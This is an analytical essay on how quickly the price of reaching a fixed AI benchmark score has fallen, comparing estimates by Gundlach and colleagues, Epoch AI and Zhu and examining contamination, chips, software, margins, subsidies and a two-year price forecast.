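Gundlach and colleagues, who released their study in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026, calculated the price of running a whole benchmark instead of the price per token. They took scores and token counts from Epoch AI, and archived prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI services. Besides GPQA Diamond, they used the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified and a mock version of the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. They counted a new data point whenever a model's price changed. GPQA Diamond has 138 points from 93 models, but SWE-bench Verified has only 21 from 19 models.

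Their equation resembles the ones that economists fitted to cars and phones:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = constant + a × logit(score) + b × time

The *logit* is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On this scale, a step from 90% to 95% is larger than a step from 50% to 55%, which matters because the last few questions usually take the most computing. The number b gives the yearly change in cost among models with the same score. The main results leave out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a buyer who cared only about score and price would never choose it.

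| Benchmark | Data points | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME (mock) | 42 | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise these results as a fall in cost of about five- to tenfold a year. The software engineering figure is much less certain than the other two. Its interval runs from an increase of nearly 50% a year to a 32-fold fall, and the researchers acknowledge that the data are consistent with no progress. Costs fell more slowly when they included every model, which they suggest is because many developers were aiming for something other than a cheap benchmark score, such as a fast response.

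Their estimates are well below most of Epoch AI's from 2025, and they offer three reasons. They count how many tokens each model uses, and recent models use more. Their data begin in April 2024 and so miss the first years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The closest match they found was work by Erol and colleagues on the "cost of pass", which fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

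How fast the price fell depended on the score. Gundlach and colleagues divided GPQA Diamond scores into ranges and tracked the cheapest models in each. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest range but only 1.7-fold in the lowest, and in the range from 40% to 60% it dropped so abruptly that no trend fitted well. The highest range covers scores that models had only recently reached. The cost of running whichever model was best at the time rose over the same period.

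### Epoch AI's estimate of 2026

Epoch AI returned to the question in September 2026 with *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which estimated the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Its search covered different models, settings for how long a model reasons, and token limits, so the cheapest option could be a strong model thinking briefly or a weak model thinking for a long time.

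The cost of a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. At this rate, the Model T's price would have fallen as much in less than six months as it did in sixteen years. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarize the work in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* and add that coarser evidence suggests a similar rate back to November 2021. Prices fell more slowly for game puzzles, by 7- to 10-fold a year, and faster for mathematics, by 16- to 19-fold.

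The summary's main example is the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached that score for an average of $0.30 a question. Just under eighteen months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. Roodman and Bye date o3 to 31 January 2025, but OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini that day and o3 itself in April, so they may have confused the two.

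At the average rate, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in eighteen months. The price in the example fell much faster because the example starts when the score was first reached, which is when prices fall fastest. Roodman and Bye report that costs fall 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, they are falling 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest this may be because a company can charge a premium while few rivals match its model, and competition and better technology then remove that premium.

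The slowdown helps explain why the other estimates disagree. Each average mixes old scores with new ones, and it will show a faster fall if it includes many recently reached scores. Gundlach and colleagues' gap between 31-fold and 1.7-fold fits this pattern, since models had reached the low scores on GPQA Diamond long before the high ones.

If the rate slows evenly over the two years after a model first manages a question, a question that costs $1 at the start will cost about 0.3 cents at the end and around 0.06 cents a year later. A business whose routine work needs only the level of performance that models reached two years ago should expect its price to fall closer to fivefold a year than 13-fold. That is still faster than the average fall for DNA sequencing in Farmer and Lafond's data, which was about 2.3-fold a year.

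Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* concludes that although users pay for a reasoning model's long working every time, the expense may not last, because the cost of a given level of capability drops so quickly.

Prices fall unevenly even within one benchmark. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026.

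### The comparison with other technologies

Roodman and Bye say that AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing did, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity. These ratios compare rates on a logarithmic scale, so "18 times faster" means that AI gets as much cheaper in one year as batteries did in 18. TechSpot's figures for batteries are consistent with this. They show a hundredfold fall in price between 1991 and 2024, which is about 13% a year, and at that rate a 13-fold fall takes a little over 18 years.

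| Technology | Period | Average yearly fall | Time to become 13 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | 2023–2026 | 92% | 1 year |
| DNA sequencing | More than two decades | About 47% | 4 years |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | About 35% | 6 years |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | About 13% | 18 years |
| Electricity | The century up to 1973 | About 5% | 54 years |

This comparison sets three years of AI prices against decades of prices for the other technologies, and a long average includes slow stretches that a short one may miss. It would be fairer to compare AI's three years with the best three years of each older technology. Farmer and Lafond measured how much yearly progress in DNA sequencing varied, which makes a rough version of this test possible. In an exceptionally good three years, two standard deviations better than average, the price of sequencing would have fallen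 about sixfold a year. AI prices would still have fallen faster, but on the same logarithmic scale they would have fallen about 1.4 times as fast, rather than four times.

The end dates have the opposite effect. The electricity series stops in 1973, about when American coal power began to get more expensive, so later data would probably have made the fall in electricity prices look slower.

The comparison also measures different things for each technology. It tracks the price of batteries per unit of energy they store and the price of computing per calculation. Better software can let a computer solve a problem with fewer calculations, and the price per calculation leaves out that gain, which AI's price at fixed performance includes. If someone tracked the cost of solving a fixed set of problems since 1940, computing would probably show a faster price decline than it does in Epoch AI's comparison.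 Nils Lehr, a reader, commented on the summary that investors were covering AI companies' losses, so some of the fall in price may not be a fall in cost.

Under most of these corrections, the price of a given level of AI performance has still fallen faster than any cost in the historical records, but over too short a period to show how long that pace can last.

### A much slower estimate

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the lowest recent estimate of the decline. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and combined scores on 64 benchmarks into one capability score for each model. A matched-model index, which tracks the prices of the same models over time, fell 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. A hedonic index, which adjusts for capability as economists adjust phone prices for features, fell about 40% a year,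 with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

The average posted price rose slightly, so the quality-adjusted fall came entirely from new models that were more capable than the old ones and cost about the same. Half of the fall came in February 2025, when the new models included DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and September 2025, when they included GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. An earlier OECD index fell by about 80% in the 22 months to January 2025, or close to 60% a year.

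A 40% annual fall means the price drops by a factor of 1.7 a year, far less than Roodman's 13. Part of the difference is that Zhu averages over all models on sale, including expensive ones, while Roodman looks for the cheapest. But Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed capability threshold, and it fell only 37% a year for one threshold and 57% for a higher one.

The rest probably comes from the number of tokens used. If a new model has the same price per token as an old one but needs a twentieth of the tokens to get the same score, the cost per question falls 20-fold, but Zhu's index does not change. GPT-5.6 Luna also came out in the last month of Zhu's period, too late to affect the result much. The result also depends heavily on the sample. For 56 models with usage records for 2025, Zhu found a fall of about sevenfold a year, and more than 20-fold after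 giving popular models more weight.

Which estimate to use depends on the purpose. Someone who has a fixed task and will switch to any cheaper model that can do it should look at the cost per question at a fixed score. A statistician measuring how much more AI the country gets for its money needs something like Zhu's index, because many customers don't switch to the cheapest model that meets their needs.

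### Benchmarks that leak into training

All of these estimates rely on benchmark scores, which can overstate a model's ability. Benchmark questions circulate on the internet, where developers collect training data, so a model may have already seen the questions and answer them without the skill being tested. Newer models have had more chances to see an old benchmark, so the price of a given score can fall faster than the price of the ability it is meant to measure. Appenzeller acknowledged that developers could train models on MMLU questions, by accident or on purpose. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes "growing questions" about how reliable benchmarks are.

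Zhu tried to find out how much this matters. Ten benchmarks link the old models in the data to the new ones, and Zhu could check nine of them for signs that a benchmark was unexpectedly easy or hard for models from some years. Six showed such signs. Contamination would produce this pattern, but other differences between models from different years could too.

Removing the six barely changed the ranking of models, but it slowed the estimated fall in price from 40% to 29% a year under Zhu's main method, and from 59% to 32% under another. The interval around the 29% estimate included no fall at all. The estimates changed because the size of the quality adjustment depends on how much more customers pay for a better model, and removing the six changed the estimate of that premium.

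The test doesn't apply directly to Roodman's result, which uses a different method and mostly different models. But the concern about contamination is even simpler there, because a cheaper model can correctly answer a question that leaked into its training data. Even on the benchmark where the price fell most slowly, it fell about sevenfold a year, so contamination would have to be severe on all five to account for most of the decline.

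### Easy scores and useful work

A low score on a multiple-choice test may be almost no evidence that a model can do useful work. GPQA Diamond has four answer choices per question, so random guessing would score about 25%, and GPT-4's 33% is only a little better. The 42% that Appenzeller tracked on MMLU, which also has four choices, is not much more impressive. Few customers would pay for a model at that level today, so a thousandfold fall in its price matters less than it sounds.

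Later studies use higher score thresholds. Epoch AI tracked the cost of scoring at least 81.25% on GPQA Diamond, as well as the 75% in its main example, according to TechSpot. Low thresholds don't necessarily exaggerate the trend, since prices fell most slowly for the lowest score range in Gundlach and colleagues' data.

But even a high exam score is different from a finished piece of work, because an exam question comes with everything needed to answer it, and the answer is short and easy to mark. Some newer benchmarks use professional tasks. Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI reviewed them in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026). They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with economic usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for that progress to indicate full automation.

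A reader called Mira raised an important objection in a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary. Mira wrote that the cost of open-ended work includes the price of using the model, "the retries, the scaffolding, the verifier" and the person who approves the result. Mira therefore expected the price of a completed, checkable task to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

Some simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a model charges 30 cents a task and gets three quarters of them right, and a person spends five minutes checking each one at $60 an hour. Each check costs $5, and wrong answers have to go back, so an accepted answer costs:

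($0.30 + $5) ÷ 0.75 = $7.07

If the model's price falls about 750-fold, from 30 cents to $0.0004, the cost of an accepted answer falls 6%, to $6.67. If the price stays at 30 cents but the model becomes right 95% of the time, the cost of an accepted answer falls 21%, to $5.58. Better reliability saves more than a lower price in this case, but measures of price at fixed performance hold reliability constant by definition.

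A fall in price matters much more when nobody has to check each answer. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post by the founder of the neuroscience data consultancy CatalystNeuro, describes using a model to read about ten thousand papers and find which ones reused certain datasets. This cost a little over $100 in August 2026. At March's prices, an equally capable model would have cost several thousand dollars, so the project had been limited to a sample. Checking each answer for five minutes would take a person more than 800 hours, so the saving is real only if the model is accurate enough for most of its answers to go unchecked.

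### Cost per completed task

Few people have measured what a completed task costs over time. CatalystNeuro's post comes close by using the cost per task on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Multi-step agent work makes up 34% of the index, and coding 24%. The cost of reaching one level on the index fell from $1.22 a task in February 2026 to $0.022 in August, a 56-fold fall in under six months. Over a full year, the post puts the fall for a given level at about 30-fold.

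This is some evidence that the rapid decline extends beyond exam questions. But the 56-fold figure describes one level soon after a model reached it, which is when prices fall fastest. The post also predicts that a given level will get 100 times cheaper in about a year. The slowdown that Roodman and Bye found makes that unlikely for a level that has been on sale for some time. The cost per task is an average over every task a model attempts, including those it fails, and it leaves out the cost of any human checking.

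Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen. Of three versions of the index, two rose and one fell, but all were too uncertain to rule out a change in the opposite direction. Zhu withdrew a per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper. The main obstacle was that Artificial Analysis had counted each model's tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all the earlier months. The data also included only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study, so they can neither confirm nor contradict the 13-fold fall reported there.

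Of the benchmarks in the other studies, SWE-bench Verified comes closest to measuring finished work, because a model has to fix a real software problem and pass automatic tests. Gundlach and colleagues had the least data for this benchmark and could not rule out that costs on it had stayed the same. Zhu recommends counting tokens every month, which would let researchers track the cost of such tasks as models and their settings change.

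## What makes AI cheaper, and how far each cause can go

Better software lets a model reach a given benchmark score with less computation. Better chips make computation cheaper. Competition cuts sellers' *margins*, the part of the price left after their costs. All three lower the price of AI at fixed performance, but some can continue longer than others. Once a company has given up its profit, for example, it has no margin left to cut. A price forecast therefore depends on how much of the past fall came from each cause.

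Gundlach and colleagues, who found prices falling about five- to tenfold a year, separated the causes by looking at open-weight models separately. They assumed that competition between sellers keeps the price of these models close to the cost of running them, so their prices should fall only because of software and chips. Dividing that fall by an estimate of how fast chips get cheaper leaves *algorithmic progress*, the reduction in computation from better models and software. If prices fell faster across all models than among open-weight ones, they attributed the difference to thinner margins.

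On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year across all models and 4.6-fold among open-weight models, which gives a factor of 1.15 for margins. They assumed 1.43 for chips, leaving 3.2 for algorithmic progress:

5.3 ≈ 3.2 × 1.43 × 1.15

The same calculation for AIME, the mathematics benchmark, gives a very different split. The percentages are shares of the fall on a logarithmic scale, where the effects of multiplied factors add up.

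| Cause | GPQA Diamond, yearly factor | Share | AIME, yearly factor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 3.2 | 70% | 3.3 | 48% |
| Cheaper chips | 1.43 | 21% | 1.43 | 15% |
| Thinner margins | 1.15 | 9% | 2.5 | 37% |
| All causes | 5.3 | 100% | 11.7 | 100% |

Companies charge the same price per token for a chemistry question as for a mathematics problem, so a real cut in margins should have lowered the cost of both benchmarks by a similar amount. Perhaps companies with closed models learned to train for mathematics sooner than open-weight developers did. That would be algorithmic progress, but this method would count it as lower margins. Without the margin factor, the rates for the two benchmarks are nearly the same, at 4.6-fold and 4.7-fold a year.

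The data are also too sparse for a precise split. The 90% interval for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond runs from 2.2-fold to 9.6-fold, almost the same as the interval for all models. These figures cover only models that improved on earlier ones in price or score. Among all open-weight models, the price fell 1.2-fold a year. That is less than the assumed gain from chips, which would mean that software had got worse.

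The chip factor matters less. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that computation gets 30% cheaper a year, but the study they cite found that a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, which is a 23% fall in cost. Correcting this raises their estimate of algorithmic progress on GPQA Diamond from 3.2-fold to 3.5-fold a year. Neil Thompson, one of Gundlach's co-authors, gives similar rates in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* for building models rather than running them, with algorithms improving 2.8-fold a year and hardware 1.4-fold.

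### Chips

Epoch AI divided the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From 2023 to the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 49% more computing power each year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Chip prices rose, but computing power per chip rose faster. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 and does about 200 times as much computation.

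Chip performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Between March 2023 and May 2024, during the slow period, the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell almost 290-fold, so better chips can explain hardly any of that fall.

These figures use the top speeds that manufacturers list, but a chip running a model often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw capacity could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The 49% figure doesn't fully include this gain.

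Chip prices also include the designer's profit. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 gave 2.3 times as much computation per dollar as its older H100, and Google's TPU v6e gave 5.9 times as much. But Epoch AI priced Nvidia's chips at what customers paid and Google's at what Google paid its manufacturers. Some of Google's advantage therefore comes from Nvidia's profit margin, which competition could reduce without any technical progress.

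Energy use per computation has fallen a little more slowly than cost. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the work a leading AI chip does per joule doubles about every two years. In 2026, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still put the improvement at roughly 40% a year. It also reported that the main processors use only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, while cooling, networking and other equipment use the rest. If that equipment did not improve, halving the processors' energy use would cut the total by only about 20%.

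### What limits chips

For decades, a smaller transistor used proportionally less power, so engineers could put twice as many on a chip without making it hotter. That stopped in the mid-2000s, when they could no longer lower the voltage in step with the size. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found the energy efficiency of computing doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2009. AI chips take two years to double their efficiency, which is slower but still fast compared with cars or power stations.

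The ultimate physical limit is much further away. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) uses this result to derive limits on how much intelligence a machine can produce per watt. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one 16-bit calculation. Even if each calculation erased a thousand bits, the chip would be using about 250,000 times the minimum. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, closing that gap would take 37 years. Engineers will probably meet practical obstacles first, such as the energy it takes to move data along wires.

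Shortages are a more immediate problem. A chip that runs large models needs a lot of fast memory, which manufacturers mount beside the processor in a single package. The International Energy Agency listed packaging and memory among the shortages holding back data centres in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026. Rojas (2026) reports in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* that the chip's price had set a record for nineteen months in a row and more than doubled in a year. The three companies that make almost all advanced memory now put AI customers first.

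That rise breaks sharply with the past. Memory chips got about 36% cheaper a year in Farmer and Lafond's data, so a doubling of the price in one year departs from the trend by about three times the typical yearly deviation. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose about 4%. Revenue per unit shipped therefore rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level, although some of this may come from a shift towards more expensive types of memory.

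Relief from high memory prices may take some time. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that price growth slowed late in the year, but that industry sources expected the leading manufacturers to cut supply by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, also reports that AI and cloud companies have signed contracts of three to five years covering up to 70% of the manufacturers' capacity.

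Rents for processors, by contrast, have been falling. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers in late 2026, after a period of high rents. In mid-October customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, while sellers were advertising a median of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74 an hour, a chip in constant use earns $24,000 a year, close to the $26,000 that Epoch AI estimates it cost to buy in 2025. The owner must also pay for electricity, the building and the rest of the server, but chips are probably still scarce if a four-year-old design can earn back most of its price in a year. If the surplus lasts, rents could fall a long way without any improvement in chips.

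### How software saves computation

A model's *parameters* are the numbers it learned in training, and a chip multiplies by them to produce each token. The computation for a task depends on how many parameters the model uses, how precisely the chip handles them and how many tokens the model processes. The cost also depends on what share of the time the chip is busy. Developers have found ways to improve all four.

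In *distillation*, developers train a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model learns more from these answers than it would from ordinary text, so it performs better for its size. A model with a tenth of the parameters needs roughly a tenth of the computation per token. However, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that cutting the computation per answer tenfold, by distillation or by training a small model for longer, takes 10 to 100 times as much training. If the extra training costs $10 million and lowers the cost of an answer from 1 cent to 0.1 cents, the developer recovers the money after about 1.1 billion answers, which a popular model may give in a day.

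A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for any one token. This reduces computation but not memory use, since the chip must still store all 47 billion. Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models were the best value among open-weight models at moderate and high scores, while conventional models were cheaper at the lowest scores. They suspect that each expert has to be a certain size to be useful, which would limit how finely developers can divide a model. But the mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so other improvements may explain part of their advantage.

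*Lower-precision arithmetic* uses fewer binary digits, or bits, for each number. Storing parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory they need by three quarters. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each step down in precision reduced energy use 3- to 3.5-fold. Rounding eventually makes the answers worse, and after going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, only the steps to 2 bits and 1 bit remain.

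*Caching* matters most for AI agents, which work in many steps and need the whole history of the task at each one. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the history. Without caching, the model processes 2.55 million tokens of input in total, because it processes the earlier history again at every step. With caching, the provider stores the results of earlier processing, and the model processes only the 100,000 new tokens in full. Gundlach and colleagues put the price of a cached token at about a tenth of the normal price, so the input would cost about one seventh as much. Cached tokens were a large part of the cost of SWE-bench Verified but made almost no difference on GPQA Diamond, where the model answers each question once.

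Caching stores results in memory, the component whose price has risen most. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, long conversations fill a chip's fast memory, and the provider then has to move stored results to slower memory or disks and back. Each new request also has to go to a machine that holds the right history.

*Batching* means processing many customers' requests together. For every token, the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. A Tom's Hardware reader explained in a comment that if 64 requests share each fetch, the chip spends much less time waiting. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that cloud chips gave 11 to 20 times as many correct answers per joule with 64 requests at a time as with one. The gain is less than 64-fold because the arithmetic still takes time, and larger batches can make each customer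 wait longer.

A provider can also send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80 million questions. Small models could answer about four fifths of them correctly. A system that chose the right model 80% of the time used 64% less energy and cost 59% less than sending every question to one large model. Perfect choices would have saved 80% of the energy, so with these models, this method can cut energy use to about a fifth at best.

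| Technique | What it reduces | Size of the saving | Can developers repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Parameters in the model | About tenfold, for 10 to 100 times as much training | Yes, when a better large model appears |
| Mixture of experts | Parameters used for each token | Mixtral uses 28% of its parameters | Mostly once |
| Lower precision | Bits per number | 3- to 3.5-fold in energy per step | A few more steps at most |
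| Caching | Repeated processing of the same text | About tenfold on reused tokens | Once |
| Batching | Time the chip spends waiting | 11- to 20-fold in energy, against single requests | Once |
| Routing | Use of large models for easy questions | Up to fivefold in energy | Once for a given set of models |

Most of these are one-time savings. A provider that already fills its batches and caches its customers' histories can improve both but can't repeat the original gain. Large providers have used batching for years, so it probably explains little of the recent fall in prices. Better engineering can still produce large gains for a while on new equipment. An analyst quoted by Nutanix, a cloud software company, found that Nvidia's GB300 systems handled 2.77 times as much work per chip on a reasoning test as they had six months earlier, almost entirely because of better software.

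### Whether new ideas can keep up the pace

Distillation and better training methods can keep improving small models, so the long-run rate of improvement depends on how quickly researchers find new methods. *Intelligence per Watt* suggests a slower rate than the price data do. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested the best model of each year that could run on a laptop or workstation, using about a million questions. The best model answered 23% of them successfully in 2023 and 71% in 2025, and the success rate per watt rose 5.3-fold. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7.

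That 3.1 covers two years, so it works out to about 1.8-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite it as similar to their own estimate of about threefold a year. The two are also not directly comparable, because the 3.1 measures how many more questions a model could answer, while their estimate measures how much cheaper the same score became.

*Intelligence per Watt* reports an 18-fold gain per joule, compared with 5.3-fold per watt, because newer chips also finished sooner and drew power for less time. Chips contributed a factor of 5.9 to the per-joule gain, and models contributed a factor of 3.1, the same as per watt. The hardware gain is probably too high for a two-year period, since the chip chosen for 2023 was a workstation card with a 2019 data sheet.

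Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research institute, combined four estimates of algorithmic progress. The inference prices reported by Gundlach and colleagues imply a 3.2-fold gain a year, and studies of the computation needed for training imply 2.7-fold for language models and 2.5-fold for image classifiers. The fourth estimate came from researchers who retrained older designs with and without individual innovations. They found that most of the gain between 2012 and 2023 came from ideas that save more computation the larger the model is, and that without this effect progress was only about 1.1-fold a year. Tadepalli gave the price estimate half the total weight and arrived at 2.5-fold a year.

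Most of these figures agree less than they appear to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, lists estimates of this kind from Epoch AI, Gundlach and colleagues, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. But Epoch AI's estimate is for the computation needed to train a model, while Gundlach and colleagues' is for the price of running one.

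Tadepalli also argues that progress will require more and more research, because researchers can find each idea only once and have already used some of the easiest, such as removing duplicate text from training data and better balancing a model's size against the amount of text it learns from. The number of people working at the leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. In his main estimate, each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

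If that relation holds, algorithmic progress depends on how fast research effort grows. If effort grew only 20% a year instead of 2.4-fold, efficiency would improve by about 22% a year instead of 2.5-fold. AI might prevent such a slowdown by doing more of the research itself, and more efficient models would supply more research for the same computing budget. Tadepalli examines whether this loop could make progress speed up with no extra chips or staff. It did so in 49% of his simulations, but he warns that this is not the probability that it will happen, because the estimates behind it are so uncertain.

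### Margins and subsidy

A common objection is that AI looks cheap only because investors are paying for part of it. In this view, companies sell below cost to win customers and will raise prices when the money runs out.

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Fortune*'s *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It therefore spent about $1.03 for every dollar of revenue. If customers kept buying the same amount, raising prices by a little over 3% would have covered the loss. If the price of reaching a given score falls fivefold a year, it drops by about 3% in roughly a week.

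A subsidy large enough to explain the whole trend would look very different. If a company broke even two years ago and had since cut its prices 25-fold with no fall in costs, it would now spend $25 for every dollar of revenue. Whether a subsidy is growing also matters more than its size. Anthropic's revenue was about twelve times as high as a year earlier, while Epoch AI's *Our latest work* finds that the company's spending on computing grows fourfold a year. Anthropic had made an operating profit in the previous quarter, and mainly blamed its operating loss on expensive short-term contracts for computing. Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

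These company-wide figures can't show whether any particular answer makes a profit. Operating costs include training the next model, so Anthropic could earn money on every answer and spend it on research. It could also lose money on heavy users with a flat monthly subscription and cover the loss with profits from business customers who pay by the token. If a cloud company sold it computing below cost, the subsidy would appear in the cloud company's accounts. One quarter at one company is weak evidence about the rest of the industry, and the cheapest models, which determine the price at fixed performance, often come from other developers.

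Open-weight models are a better test of whether prices cover running costs. Many companies sell access to the same model and customers can switch between them, so a company can't easily win long-term customers by selling at a loss. Yet open-weight prices fell 4.6- to 4.7-fold a year on both benchmarks. But those prices don't have to cover training, which the developer paid for before publishing the model. If investors stopped paying for training, customers could keep using existing open-weight models at about the cost of running them, but cheaper and better ones would arrive more slowly.

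Thinner margins can lower prices for only a few years. Even if a company started by charging ten times its costs, cutting prices 2.5-fold a year, as in the AIME figures, would eliminate its margin in two and a half years. Roodman and Bye suggest that each new level of performance may start with its own premium, which competition then removes, but this would not lower prices further for a customer who stays at an old level.

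### A forecast for the next two years

Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors gives a rough idea of how far prices might fall. Take a fall of fivefold a year, close to the GPQA Diamond estimate and to the rate for scores that models reached two years ago. After two years the median forecast is 5 × 5, a 25-fold fall. The uncertainty depends on K, the size of the yearly shocks, and nobody has measured K for AI over enough years. The line that Farmer and Lafond fitted to their technologies gives a rough value:

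K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly fall in the logarithm of cost)

The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61, so K is about 1.24. With a trend estimated from five yearly changes (m = 5) and a forecast two years ahead (τ = 2):

typical error = K × √(τ + τ²/m) = 1.24 × √2.8 ≈ 2.08

This error is on the logarithmic scale, so the forecast could typically be off by a factor of e^2.08, or about 8, in either direction. The one-standard-deviation range is therefore a 3-fold to 200-fold fall. A company that spends $10,000 a month on a fixed task can expect to pay about $400 a month in two years, but anything from $50 to about $3,200 would be unsurprising.

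The calculation extrapolates the relation between speed of improvement and shocks well beyond its data. Even DNA sequencing improved by only 0.84 a year on the logarithmic scale, about half of AI's 1.61. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve to the same data, which gives a K of only 0.71 for AI and a range from 8-fold to 82-fold.

The forecast also omits their correction for small samples. K is uncertain because it is estimated from so few yearly changes, and the correction doubles the expected squared error when m is 5. With the correction, the range would run from about 1.3-fold to more than 400-fold. Even five yearly changes is a generous assumption, since the best AI price data begin in 2023. With only three, the correction can't be calculated because its formula divides by zero.

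The range implies about a 6% chance that the price will be higher in two years than it is now. That is too pessimistic, because the price at fixed performance rarely rises. A long memory shortage could raise it, but only if the shortage outweighed two years of better software.

The formula doesn't use any information about why prices fall. The causes can provide a separate check:

| What continues | Yearly fall | Fall after two years |
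|---|---|---|
| Software, chips and margins, at the GPQA Diamond rates | 5.3-fold | 28-fold |
| Software and chips only, at the same rates | 4.6-fold | 21-fold |
| Software at 1.8-fold a year, chips at 1.49-fold | 2.6-fold | 7-fold |
| Chips only, at 1.49-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold |

Only the last case, in which software stops improving altogether, falls outside the range of 3-fold to 200-fold.

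## Why the best AI systems cost more to run each year

The forecast that a $10,000 monthly bill will fall to about $400 applies to a company that keeps doing the same task to the same standard. A company that switches to the best model whenever a new one appears may pay more each year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving a fixed benchmark score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year, but in the same data the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

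A new record score can cost more to reach even though the price of inference has fallen. This happens when the amount of inference needed grows by a larger factor than the price falls. For example, if a new record takes 100 times as much inference as the old one at a tenth of the price, it costs ten times as much. If it took only five times as much inference, it would cost half as much.

The price gap between an adequate model and the best one can widen quickly. Suppose the best model costs $1 a question, and over the next year the price of matching its score falls fivefold while the price of the best score available triples. Last year's best score then costs 20 cents a question and this year's costs $3, or 15 times as much. Buyers decide how much of the improvement to take as savings, just as American car buyers took most of theirs as heavier, more powerful cars.

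The 3- to 18-fold range is wide partly because the data include only seven record-holders on GPQA Diamond and five each on the mathematics and software benchmarks.

### How much progress came from spending more

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have risen if nobody had spent more on each run. They fitted two equations and compared the results:

logit(score) = constant + b × time

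logit(score) = constant + c × time + d × log(cost of running the benchmark)

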